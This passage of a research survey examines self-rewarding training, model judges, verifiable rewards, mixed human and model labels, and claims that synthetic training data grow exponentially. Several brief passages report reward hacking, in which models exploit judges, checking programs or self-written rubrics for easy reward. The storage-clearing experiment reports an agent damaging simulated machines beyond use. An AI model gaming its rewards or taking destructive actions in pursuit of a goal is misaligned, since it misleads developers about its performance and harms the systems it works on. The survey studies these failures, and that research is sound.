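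In other cases the self-reward was misleading. When the researchers used it to choose among a GPT-3.5 model's answers to the school-level problems, it favoured short answers, which have higher probabilities but leave out the working. The 50 attempts almost always included a correct answer for every model and task they tried, so a judge that reliably recognised correct answers would have improved the models much more.

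### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, set out to measure how much a model can gain from its own verdicts. Let J(f) be the average score of generator f's answers, and let f[g] stand for the same answers after judge g has filtered or reweighted them. The generation-verification gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f)

In the maths example, the gap is 63 − 30 = 33 percentage points. A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the room left for improvement. Here that is 33 out of a possible 70, or 47%.

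They calculate the gap before retraining the model, because retraining can raise scores for reasons unrelated to judging. Two of their models improved by more than the gap in the first round because they had learned to put their answers in the format the test required.

The researchers tested base models, which had no feedback training, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with up to 72 billion parameters. They mostly used the same two kinds of maths problem as Huang and colleagues. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then judged them. In one version it gave the probability that an answer was correct, in another it reasoned before giving a score, and in a third it compared answers in a knockout tournament.

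When the models reasoned before scoring, each tenfold increase in pretraining computation added roughly the same amount to the relative gap, though the amount differed between model families. The absolute gap showed no such trend, presumably because better models have less room to improve.

The smallest models, including Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, gained nothing from almost any form of self-judgment, even though they got a fair number of answers right. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) gives small models an easier task and finds a similar weakness. Models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters saw the correct answer and wrote themselves a hint, and the researchers filtered out hints that gave the answer away. The hints generally didn't improve the models' predictions, and longer hints often went with worse results. So a small model may be unable to use information it has.

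The relative gap grows with model size. Optimists can cite this as evidence that each generation of models will judge better than the last. It is also consistent with a ceiling set by the judge's own knowledge, because the growth comes from pretraining, which brings in more human-written text and more computation from outside the feedback loop.

Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of judging and retraining with four Qwen models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, so filtering a model's answers by its own verdicts hardly improved them any more. The large models took about as many rounds as the small ones. This is what we would expect from the maths example if a judge repeats its mistakes, but the models' answers also became less varied, which left less to select from.

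Some tasks had no gap to begin with. The table shows results for three Qwen 2 models on 3,610 trivia questions and 288 small sudoku puzzles, with accuracy in per cent and the gap in percentage points.

| Model size | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

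Song and colleagues suggest that checking a trivia answer takes the same knowledge as giving it, because a model has either learned the fact or not. Sudoku is a standard example of a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check, and using the largest model's own verdicts on its answers roughly tripled its accuracy. The smaller models gained nothing, probably because they had seen few examples of sudoku checking in pretraining and couldn't reason well enough to make up for it. Whether checking is easier than answering therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

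### Checking facts

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives a more complicated account of factual questions. The researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and wrote ten sentences stating each one. They then trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on the sentences. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it when asked, though with more training the ability to produce it usually caught up. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the gap reopened because the ability to produce the original facts faded much faster than the ability to confirm them.

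Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in commercial models when they asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Checking was easier than answering only for facts that were neither obscure nor well covered. The models could do neither for obscure facts and both for well-covered ones. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If it rejected its own wrong answers at that rate, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%.

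A model would probably do worse at checking its own answers than at checking the wrong scores that Davidson and colleagues supplied. The models in Song and colleagues' trivia test had to reject mistakes they had just made, and a model is likely to find its own mistakes hard to reject. A further test with music charts also suggests this. When asked whether a song had held a certain position in a certain week, models rejected a random top-ten song more reliably than the song that had held that position a week earlier or later. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether models can use their checking ability to improve themselves, so the two sets of results don't directly conflict.

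Judges can also be out of date. When the researchers changed one of their invented facts and trained a model on the new version, the model gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one. Nothing in the new training sentences indicated that the old answer was now wrong. If a developer used such a model as a judge, its labels would not favour the current answer over the outdated one, however many the developer collected.

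### A guarantee for self-rewarding training

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeated self-rewarding training can succeed even when the starting model is poor. This might seem to remove the ceiling. In the paper's setting, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model assigns to it. In each round, the model writes *n* pairs of answers, and training shifts probability towards the likelier answer in each pair.

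Fu and colleagues measure the quality of the starting model by κ₀, the average of 1/*p* over prompts, where *p* is the probability of the model's most likely answer. A large κ₀ means that the model spreads its probability thinly over many answers. Huang and colleagues call the same quantity coverage. Fu and colleagues first show that a single round of training on *n* pairs can fail. In the worst case, the share of prompts on which the new model gives its most likely answer no more than half the time is at least about √(κ₀/*n*), ignoring some logarithms and a factor for the model's complexity. If κ₀ is a million, a developer with a million pairs can't rely on one round.

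Their main theorem covers *T* rounds. It bounds the share of prompts on which the final model still gives its likeliest answer with a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound is

(1 / (γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

The second term in the square brackets is the effect of a poor start, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. What remains falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, as in ordinary statistical learning.

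The theorem assumes that the type of model can represent the ideal result of each round's training. It also requires two quantities to stay above zero for every prompt in every round. One is *c*, the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to its own most likely answer. The other is γ, the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely.

For long answers, *c* can be extremely small. If each word of a 200-word answer has a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of less than one in a billion. Ignoring the other factors, the developer would need more than a billion pairs per round before the bound guaranteed anything.

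The exponential improvement is also less impressive than it looks, because further rounds can at most halve the bound. Since *c* covers the starting model as well as the later ones, κ₀ cannot exceed 1/*c*, so the term for a poor start is never larger than the term next to it.

In the theorem, the reward is just how probable the answer already was under the model. Fu and colleagues treat that probability as a stand-in for quality, and write that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". The theorem does not cover the method Yuan and colleagues used, in which the model read each answer and scored it against written criteria.

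Most importantly, the guarantee does not cover correctness. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" 60% of the time and "Canberra" 40% of the time. Self-rewarding training of this kind pushes "Sydney" towards 100%, which is a success by the theorem's standard. A model that answered "yes" to every question with complete certainty would also fully meet that standard.

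## The case that growth needs a signal from outside the model

If a model confidently answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, training on its own confidence will not change the answer to "Canberra", however long the training lasts. A single entry in an answer key would correct it. Some researchers therefore accept that models can write and judge nearly all of their training data, and that the amount can grow for a long time, but only if something the models do not control keeps correcting them.

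Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) say in *Survival is the Only Reward* that the training signal must come from outside the model, depend on what the model actually did, and be hard for the model to manipulate. They don't think a second model acting as a checker is enough, because they expect the two to drift into rewarding each other's tricks.

In the earlier maths example, a judge that kept accepting the same 14 wrong solutions held the generator at 63% accuracy. An answer key would accept all the right solutions and none of the wrong ones, so accuracy on that problem could approach 100%. The developer could then move on to harder problems, where the key would be just as reliable. The limit would then be the supply of problems of suitable difficulty. Checking an answer that has an even chance of being right provides one bit of information, compared with about 0.08 bits for an answer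 that has a 1% chance. *AgentV-RL* (2026), which trains a judge on checkable problems, leaves out those where the judge's attempts are all right or all wrong, because training needs both kinds of attempt to compare.

### Answers, tests and proofs

A reward based on an outside check is called a verifiable reward. The simplest check compares the model's final answer with a known one. This takes almost no compute, but somebody must have solved the problem already, so it suits exam and competition questions much better than open research.

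Even comparing an answer with a key can go wrong, for example when a program rejects "0.5" because the key says "1/2". *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes using fixed rules to check logic, code and instruction-following, but a model to check science and maths answers. In a trial of 450 training steps, the model checker worked 2.0% better on average than a standard answer-matching program. A model can usually judge whether two answers are equivalent much more easily than whether one is right.

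A final-answer check also gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound argument. *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains a model to reason about audio, adds a second reward to address this. A copy of the model compares the model's attempts with one another, and each attempt earns 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie. The check against known answers still rewards accuracy, and the comparisons distinguish between attempts that the check scores equally.

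For code, the check is usually a set of tests, and most of the work is in writing them. Models can do some of this work too. In *UnifiedPlayers* (2026), models write the tasks, the solutions and the programs that verify them. The outside signal comes from running each verifier on the original solutions and on deliberately broken copies, since a verifier that passes both evidently checks very little.

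*SCALECUA* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that operate a computer. Its pipeline generated 27,851 tasks, each with a short program that checks the result. Experts who audited 160 examples agreed with these programs 82.5% of the time. That is only slightly better than the 78% agreement between Lee and colleagues' large judge and human raters, even though people are less likely to dispute whether an agent completed a task than which summary is better. A fixed program also repeats its mistakes, which biases the feedback, and an agent can learn to exploit them.

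Proof checkers are the strictest of these tools. A program such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof, so a faulty proof has almost no chance of passing. But someone first has to state the theorem in the checker's language, and an error there can lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement. Proof checkers work for mathematics and software with a precise specification, but they can't assess writing such as a letter of condolence.

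### Consequences in an environment

Dodgson and colleagues used an even simpler signal. They gave a small open model access to a simulated network of Linux machines and told it to free up storage space. The model explored the machines, listed possible strategies, and wrote and ran code. When an attempt freed space, every step that led to that result went into the training data for the next version. Nobody judged the quality of the code, so the main costs were building the simulation and running the model.

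In separate test runs, the first version of the model gained an average of 5.2 gigabytes, the second 18.1 and the thirteenth 25.6. The training set grew from 5,000 rows for the second version to 60,000 for the thirteenth, so the thirteenth gained about 40% more space than the second with twelve times as much data. The model kept its early gains but improved much more slowly than its training set grew.

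The signal also covered only storage. The model sometimes damaged the machines beyond use, and the researchers then had to generate a new network.

Most real tasks are harder to measure than free disk space. *OSReward* (2026) points out that human-written checks for computer tasks are expensive to write and work only for the tasks they were designed for. One compromise is a model judge that looks for evidence before giving a verdict. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains such a judge to write checks that specify what evidence to look for and where to find it. In one case, a check that included the location took two steps, while one that left it out failed after nine.

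An agent trained on this judge's verdicts solved 47.1% of tasks at least once in four attempts, up from 43.9% before training. When an untrained version of the judge supplied the verdicts, the figure was 45.7%. The judge can still misread the evidence, but its verdicts no longer depend only on information already in the model.

### Buying true answers only where they matter

When outside labels are expensive, a developer can buy some and use model labels for the rest. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied which questions to buy labels for, using a training set of 17,398 maths questions. The model writes eight answers to each question, and training treats the most common one as correct, although nobody has checked it. Training only on these pseudo-labels helps at first, but performance later collapses as the model reinforces its own mistakes. The researchers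 limited true answers to 20% of the questions.

An answer that matches the label earns a reward of 1, and any other earns 0. The training algorithm then rescales the eight rewards so that their average is zero and their standard deviation is one. The rescaled rewards are called advantages, and they determine how strongly training encourages or discourages each answer. Wang, Lu and colleagues measure the value of a true label by how far it changes the advantages:

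corrective gap = √(Σ (Aᵢ − Ãᵢ)²)

where Aᵢ is answer i's advantage under the true label and Ãᵢ is its advantage under the pseudo-label.

Suppose the model answers "12" five times and "15" three times. If 12 is correct, the true label changes nothing and the gap is 0. If 15 is correct, the pseudo-label pushes every answer in the wrong direction, and the gap is 5.7, the largest possible. If both are wrong, the gap is 2.8, because the true label stops training from rewarding "12" but there is no correct answer to reward. The questions most worth paying to label are therefore those where the correct answer appears but loses the vote.

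Calculating the gap requires the true answer, so the researchers trained two small classifiers to estimate the gap in advance. The first estimates whether the majority answer is right, using the spread of the answers, their lengths and the model's internal activations. In the maths experiments with the two larger models, the quarter of questions whose majority answers look most reliable keep their pseudo-labels, with less weight where the classifier is less sure. For the other questions, the second classifier estimates how many of the minority answers are right, and the researchers use this to calculate the expected gap. They obtain true answers for the questions with the largest expected gaps, up to the 20% limit, and leave the remaining 55% out of training. Both classifiers learn from these true answers as training continues.

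The table shows average accuracy on six maths tests, in per cent, for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Labels used in training | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Pseudo-labels only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| True answers for a random 20%, pseudo-labels for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| True answers for a selected 20%, reliable pseudo-labels, the rest dropped | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
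| True answers for every question | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

The selective method achieved 88% of full labelling's improvement over pseudo-labels for the largest model and 55% for the middle one. On a set of logic puzzles, the smallest model scored 3.6% with pseudo-labels, 21.0% with the selective method and 20.9% with full labelling.

Getting true answers for the same number of randomly chosen questions brought no clear benefit, because the model still trained on wrong pseudo-labels for the other questions. Training on the random 20% alone worked better than training on it together with the pseudo-labels. Even choosing questions by their exact gaps, calculated from the answer key, raised the largest model's score only to 39.5% when all the other pseudo-labels were kept. So a small set of true labels helps most if the developer also uses it to decide which pseudo-labels to discard.

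The researchers simulated buying labels by revealing answers from an existing key, so every label was free and presumably correct. The 20% limit applies to each batch of questions, and training goes through the whole set twice. If the second pass selects different questions from the first, the share of questions with revealed answers could reach 40%.

### Sending each comparison to a person or a model

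Preferences have no answer key, so a true label has to come from a person. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out which comparisons to send to people. Using 10,000 comparisons with both a human and a model label, they trained a predictor to estimate how well a reward model would perform if trained on any mixture of the two. They then chose the mixture with the best predicted performance.

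Reward models trained on these mixtures of human and model labels beat those trained on either kind alone. Miranda and colleagues found that human labels could be particularly useful for prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex intentions. Perhaps models judge simple cases well enough, and people also struggle with the hardest ones.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) notes that these experiments covered reward models and choosing the best of several answers, and left open whether the benefit carries over to training a generator. The paper's method does train the generator. People label a limited number of comparisons, a model supplies probabilities for the rest, and the authors evaluate how well the trained generator serves people with different preferences.

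*RLTHF* (2025) trains a reward model on model-generated labels and then looks for the labels that fit it worst. People check many of these, but the method reverses the most extreme ones automatically. This saves work but could reinforce a bias. If the labelling model nearly always prefers longer answers, the reward model will learn the same preference, and the few labels that favour shorter answers will look like mistakes.

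*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) sends experts the cases where models disagree on the label, and uses the experts' feedback to revise the models' labelling instructions. The revised instructions worked better than ones experts had written by hand. However, a case on which every model makes the same mistake would never reach an expert.

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses similar routing but sends the uncertain cases to a more expensive model. That may improve the labels, but it adds no new human judgment. Routing by uncertainty or disagreement works least well when models are confidently wrong. Having people label a random sample as well would catch some of those mistakes, though they would also have to check many correct verdicts.

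### One model that both answers and judges

On its Kimi website, the Chinese company Moonshot AI gives maths and competition coding as typical checkable tasks, and says that people usually regard writing a research report as uncheckable. Its Kimi K2 model, released in 2025, acts as its own judge on uncheckable tasks. It writes several answers to a prompt and compares them in pairs against written criteria. Some criteria describe the company's general values, some are meant to block known tricks, and people wrote others for particular kinds of request. Moonshot first used preference datasets to train the model to judge.

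K2 also continues to train on tasks with outside checks, and the results continually update how it judges. If the judge rates a confident proof above a hesitant one, and the confident proof has the wrong answer, training can correct that preference. AgentV-RL uses a simple version of this, in which the judge receives a reward of +1 when its verdict matches the known truth and −1 when it doesn't.

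The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes extending model judges to coding and search agents. The judges supplement the verified rewards, so an outside check can test whether a program runs while a judge scores its appearance or the level of detail. Moonshot uses several sets of criteria to make it harder for the model to exploit any one of them.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train one network jointly to write and judge answers to tasks that are hard to check. DeepSeek, the model's developer, reports needing "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", because the model can use its own reasoning to generalise from them.

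These designs depend on whether judging skills carry over from one kind of task to another. *URPO* (2025), which also trains one model in both roles, argues that practice on checkable reasoning problems makes the model better at comparing answers in general. That is plausible for some parts of judging, such as spotting a contradiction or a missed instruction. But maths answers don't show how much detail a reader wants in a travel plan. If long and short solutions are right equally often, checking them won't correct a judge that favours long essays.

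There is only indirect evidence on whether a judge trained on tasks with human-written checks can judge tasks without them. OSReward trained a small judge to be less lenient towards failed computer tasks, and the judge stayed less lenient on three other sets of tasks. It also beat general open models up to 44 times its size on all three. But these tasks had human-written checks too, so the experiment did not test the judge on tasks without them.

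*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that a judge that improves at algebra will also improve at essays. It found no significant correlation between how well models judged safety on three datasets. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the best judge on one dataset and among the worst on another, multilingual one. Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked first in Korean but seventh in Japanese. These results compare existing models and don't measure the effect of training. A better test would train two judges that differ only in whether they practised on checkable tasks, then compare their judgements of essays with people's.

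Some researchers keep an outside reference even when the model does most of the judging. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), a model writes its own checklist before answering. The model could earn easy rewards by choosing trivial criteria, so training also scores its answers against a reference checklist. *VeriFine* (2026) trains a model with a judge that changes from round to round, but measures progress with a fixed judge that compares the model's reasoning with expert-verified versions.

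### Noisy people and narrow checks

An optimist about model feedback can reply that outside checks cover only a small part of what people use models for, and that human labels, the main alternative, often contain errors too. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) examined labels for what a text reveals about its speaker. Routine human labels were usually right when present, but for most categories they missed a large share of the cases, often around half. A model caught some of the missed cases, including an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which should have been labelled "vegetarian".

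*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tested several ways of labelling preferences against human-verified labels. People working without language model tools matched the verified labels 81% of the time on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones. Models guided by human labels, including relevant examples retrieved for each case, matched 93% and 84%. The same project produced the verified labels, so they may favour its method, but the result still suggests that unaided people are not always the best reference.

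Model labels can also outperform human labels when there are more of them. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained small classifiers to detect hate speech on TikTok. With 3,800 labels from each source, labels from the better of two models worked as well as human labels or slightly better. A larger set of 24,774 labels from that model cost a tenth as much as the human set and gave better results on three of the four classifiers tested.

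These results weaken the case for using people by default, but human labels can still correct a model if their mistakes are independent of the model's. In 1,000 pairs where the shorter answer is better, people who are right 70% of the time would choose it about 700 times, while a judge that always picks the longer answer would never choose it. Human labels would not help if people shared the bias, as OpenAI's labelers did when they favoured longer summaries.

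### When "human" labels come from a model

AI companies still pay for human judgment on a large scale. Cox (2026) reports in the 404 Media article *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that some of OpenAI's projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, whose work includes rating and criticising ChatGPT's answers. Reviewers may not use AI, even for grammar or translation, and contractors have been fired for doing so. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

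One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted using AI and showed Cox an apparent termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. These accounts are anonymous and don't show how common the practice is. But the companies' rules suggest that they see value in human judgments that they can't get from another model.

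Human labels lose that value when labellers secretly use a model. Suppose a model judge agrees with people 80% of the time, and a developer buys 1,000 human labels to measure this. If 300 of the labels are copies of the judge's own verdicts, the measured agreement rises to 86%. The copies hide 30% of the mistakes the developer bought the labels to find. If the developer also trains on the labels, the copied ones reinforce the judge's bias.

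Random answers do less harm here. If contractors had chosen at random for those 300 labels, measured agreement would have fallen to 71%, giving the developer a reason to investigate. (Cox also spoke to a contractor for several AI companies who admitted sometimes choosing at random and sometimes deliberately choosing the worst answer.) Contractors who copy from a different company's model would add information from that model, but the developer could have bought the model's judgments directly for much less.

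Copied labels are also hard to detect. The internal instructions that Cox obtained tell reviewers to look at the overall pattern of a person's work and not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. They also tell reviewers not to explain their suspicions, since this would help people hide their AI use.

Even honest annotators can pass on a model's mistakes if they see its label before choosing their own. To prevent this, WhoSaidIt showed annotators the model's labels only after they had recorded their own.

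## Whether the training data really grow exponentially

Optimists and critics of model feedback agree that it lets training data grow much faster than people could label them. Exponential growth is a stronger claim, because it means that the amount of data multiplies by the same factor in every round. A dataset that triples each round becomes 243 times as large after five rounds and about 59,000 times as large after ten.

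### Who makes the claim

The researchers who developed the main methods did not claim that training data grow exponentially. Lee and colleagues suggest that model labels may be "a viable substitute for human labels". Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, describe a way to grow a set of training tasks "at a low cost with almost no human labeling". Both claims are about price and labour. Yuan and colleagues go further and write of "a kind of virtuous circle", but they mean that a better model gives itself better rewards, and they expect the effect to level off.

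*Will we run out of data?* (2022) is about the supply of human-written text, but it says that adding model-written text could make the stock of training data "expand dramatically in principle". It cites a report that OpenAI alone generates 100 billion words a day. At that rate, the stock would grow linearly, by about 36 trillion words a year.

*The Narcissus Hypothesis* (2025) comes closest to an explicit claim of exponential growth. It describes synthetic data as "potentially duplicating generation by generation in a geometric series", which would be exponential. But this is a conjecture about what could happen without further controls, and it applies to everything that AI systems help to produce, including people's conversations with chatbots. It does not cover how many examples a training pipeline would accept.

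Fu and colleagues use "exponentially" to describe how quickly the influence of a poor starting model fades over repeated rounds of training, not how quickly the training data grow.

The impression of exponential growth may come partly from the mathematician I. J. Good's older idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which each improvement makes the next one easier. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improving systems and found that nearly all are about a more limited process, in which a system improves against a fixed standard.

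### Three patterns of growth

Some pipelines multiply the dataset only once. The developer starts with a fixed set of human-written prompts and has a model write a few variations on each, as Anthropic did when it expanded its set of harmful prompts 4.3-fold for Constitutional AI.

In other pipelines, the data grow in proportion to the computing used. The developer leaves the generator and judge running, and they add about as many examples each day as the day before. If the developer's budget doubles every year, the yearly output doubles too, but this exponential growth comes entirely from the increased spending, not from the existing data.

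Seeded growth is different, because each round's output becomes the raw material for the next. If the model writes *k* new candidates for every example it already has, and the judge accepts a share *a* of them, then the number of examples after the next round is

N(t+1) = N(t)(1 + k·a)

With four candidates per example and half of them accepted, every example leads to two more, so the total triples each round. A set of 1,000 examples grows to 243,000 after five rounds.

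Only seeded growth is exponential, and only while *k* and *a* stay constant. Computing power must also grow as fast as the data. In this example, the model writes 4,000 candidates in the first round and 324,000 in the fifth. Once the developer can't run a larger round than the last, growth becomes linear.

### What the extra labels are worth

Even if the number of labels grew exponentially, the information in them might grow more slowly. When a model writes new examples by imitating old ones and the same judge labels them all, the labels are likely to share some errors.

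Statisticians measure this effect by asking how many independent labels would be equally informative. If the errors in *N* labels are independent, each with variance σ², their average has a variance of σ²/N. If every two errors have a correlation of *r*, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)r. The effective number of labels is therefore

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

As *N* grows, this approaches 1/r and never exceeds it. The table shows the effect of growing from 1,000 to 243,000 labels at different correlations.

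| Correlation between errors | Effective number at 1,000 labels | Effective number at 243,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 243,000 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 996 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 10 |

A correlation of 0.01 is too weak to notice in a handful of labels, yet it makes 242,000 additional labels worth about nine independent ones. The 0.01 is an assumption, and the true value will differ between pipelines. Lambert's rule of thumb, that model labels have little noise but more bias, suggests that the correlation is usually higher for model labels than for human ones.

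The formula applies to one question at a time, such as how much readers care about length. A reward model learns about many such questions at once, and labels on a new topic can still teach it about that topic. So a dataset with an effective number of 100 on one question may contain much more than 100 labels' worth of information overall. But where the judge makes the same mistake throughout, adding more labels soon stops helping.

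### Self-Instruct

Self-Instruct is the best-known example of growing a large dataset from a small amount of human work. The researchers and their labmates wrote a starting pool of 175 tasks, each with one worked example. They showed GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, eight tasks from the pool and had it continue the list. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and answers for the new tasks, and those that passed filtering were added to the pool.

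The final set contained 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples. Its expansion factor, meaning the number of training examples per human-made example, was about 470.

The data grew in proportion to the computing used, even though new tasks joined the pool and helped to prompt later ones. Each request gave GPT-3 eight example tasks, six of them from the human-written set, and the list always stopped before the sixteenth task. A request could therefore add at most seven instructions, whether the pool held 200 tasks or 50,000, and producing the whole set took at least 7,500 requests. A larger pool gave the model more varied examples to imitate, but it did not make the pool grow faster.

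The expansion factor also counts bad examples. When one of the researchers checked 200 of them, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable. Only 54% of the examples were valid in every respect. If the sample was representative, the dataset had about 45,000 fully valid examples, and the expansion factor was closer to 250. (Wang, Kordi and colleagues argue that many of the flawed examples were still useful, since most were in the right format or partly correct.)

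Training on the data made GPT-3 much better at following instructions, but most of the benefit came early. On 252 new tasks resembling what users might ask for, human ratings almost stopped improving after 16,000 instructions. Results on a benchmark of standard language tasks stopped improving after a few hundred. When a better OpenAI model rewrote the answers to all the training tasks, the trained model's results on the 252 new tasks improved by 10%. Improving the answers therefore helped more than increasing the number of instructions from 16,000 to 52,000.

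### Self-rewarding training, round by round

Yuan and colleagues retrained the model between batches, which Self-Instruct never did, so in principle each version could produce better data than the last. The table gives their results. The win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, and the last column shows how often the model ranked two answers in the same order as people had.

| Version | Data added | Win rate | Agreement with people |
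|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,200 examples of answering and 1,630 of judging | 9.94% | 78.7% |
| Second | 3,964 preference pairs | 15.38% | 80.4% |
| Third | 6,942 preference pairs | 20.44% | 81.7% |

The running totals of training pairs were 4,830, 8,794 and 15,736. These are increases of 82% and then 79%, similar enough to fit exponential growth, but two increases are too few to distinguish it from a steady rise in batch size. Nothing in the method tied the size of a batch to the size of the previous one. A separate, unchanging model wrote the prompts, so the number of pairs depended on how many prompts the researchers requested and how many survived filtering. Each version also trained only on the newest batch of pairs, not on the running total.

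The judge improved mostly because of the human data. The model agreed with people 65.1% of the time before it was trained on the 1,630 judging examples, which the researchers had selected using human rankings. Those examples raised its agreement by 13.6 percentage points, while nearly 11,000 pairs that the model made itself raised it by only 3 more. The win rates probably overstate the improvement, because the answers' average length more than doubled between the first and third versions.

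Yuan and colleagues stopped at three versions, though not because the method had failed. They write that they "only ran three iterations in a single setting", call the results preliminary, and leave the effect of further rounds to later research. The first version learned only from the seed data, so the model had trained on its own judgments just twice.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on its own judgments for four rounds. The researchers suspected that self-rewarding training levels off because it does little to train the model as a judge. So they gave the model a third role, in which it compared two of its own judgments of the same answer and chose the more accurate one. The model then trained on both these choices and its preferences between answers.

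The amount of training data did not grow. The researchers drew 5,000 prompts for each round from a fixed pool of 20,000. For every prompt, the model wrote 7 answers and judged each one 11 times, or 35,000 answers and 385,000 judgments per round. These yielded at most 5,000 pairs of answers and 5,000 pairs of judgments. After the second round, the researchers stopped training the judge, so the maximum fell from 10,000 pairs per round to 5,000.

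The model kept improving anyway, and its length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Ordinary self-rewarding training with the same length controls reached 35.5% and gained only 0.6 points in its last round. But the judge's agreement with human rankings peaked at 66.6% in the second round and fell to 63.0% by the fourth, slightly below its level before the first.

The researchers settled on 11 judgments per answer because, in early tests, using more did not improve agreement with human judgments and sometimes reduced it. The formula for effective labels predicts this when a judge repeats its errors.

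Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, ran three rounds with Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters. Each round used the same logic puzzles, about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. The model wrote 8 answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. In the first round, an answer counted as right if at least 60% of the verdicts were "right", and as wrong if at least 60% were "wrong". The researchers discarded the other answers.

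Accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, then to 43.3% and 44.1%, so the gains shrank from 9.7 points to 2.6 and then 0.8. Even the 0.8-point gain overstates the benefit of a third round, because it comes from the best of four thresholds the researchers tried for accepting answers. The other three left the model less accurate than it had been after the second round.

The share of puzzles that the model could solve at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. Training enabled the model to solve very few additional puzzles, but it made correct answers more frequent on those the model could already sometimes solve, which is the sharpening that Huang and colleagues describe.

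Qi and colleagues also trained the same model on between 5,000 and 40,000 self-made pairs from a broader set of reasoning questions. Results mostly improved up to 20,000 pairs and then levelled off, though on two of the five tests they got worse between 20,000 and 40,000. The researchers blame repetitive data and the judge's mistakes, and recommend stricter filtering and more varied prompts rather than more data.

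### Whether quality could compound instead

An optimist could accept all this but argue that the number of examples is the wrong measure. If each version judges better than the last, and so trains a better successor, progress could accelerate even with batches of constant size.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, explain how to test this. A researcher would apply an earlier and a later version of whatever produces the improvements to the same starting model, with the same budget, and compare the results. Repeating the test over several versions would show whether the later version's advantage grows.

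A run of successful rounds can't replace this test. Yuan and colleagues' third version beat their second, but it had a better starting point and 75% more preference pairs as well as a better judge. Of the 26 studies Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined that claimed a better procedure for self-improvement, only 4 compared earlier and later procedures from the same start with equal resources. The rounds described above show little sign of acceleration, and in the puzzle experiment each gain was less than a third of the one before.

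### What slows the growth

A model that keeps writing prompts starts to repeat itself. Self-Instruct rejected any new instruction whose wording overlapped too much with one already in the pool. As the pool grows, each new instruction is compared with more existing ones, so a larger share should be rejected. The filter compares only words, so it would accept both "Give tips for staying calm during a talk" and "How can speakers control their nerves?", which mean nearly the same thing. The number of instructions can therefore keep rising after the model has stopped producing new ideas.

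Training can make the repetition worse. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learns to choose how to update its own weights. In one setting, the number of different choices per hundred rose from 64 in the first round to 82 in the second, then fell to 39 and finally to 5, because training had concentrated on a few choices that earned high rewards. A model rewarded for writing successful prompts, rather than for choosing updates, could narrow in the same way.

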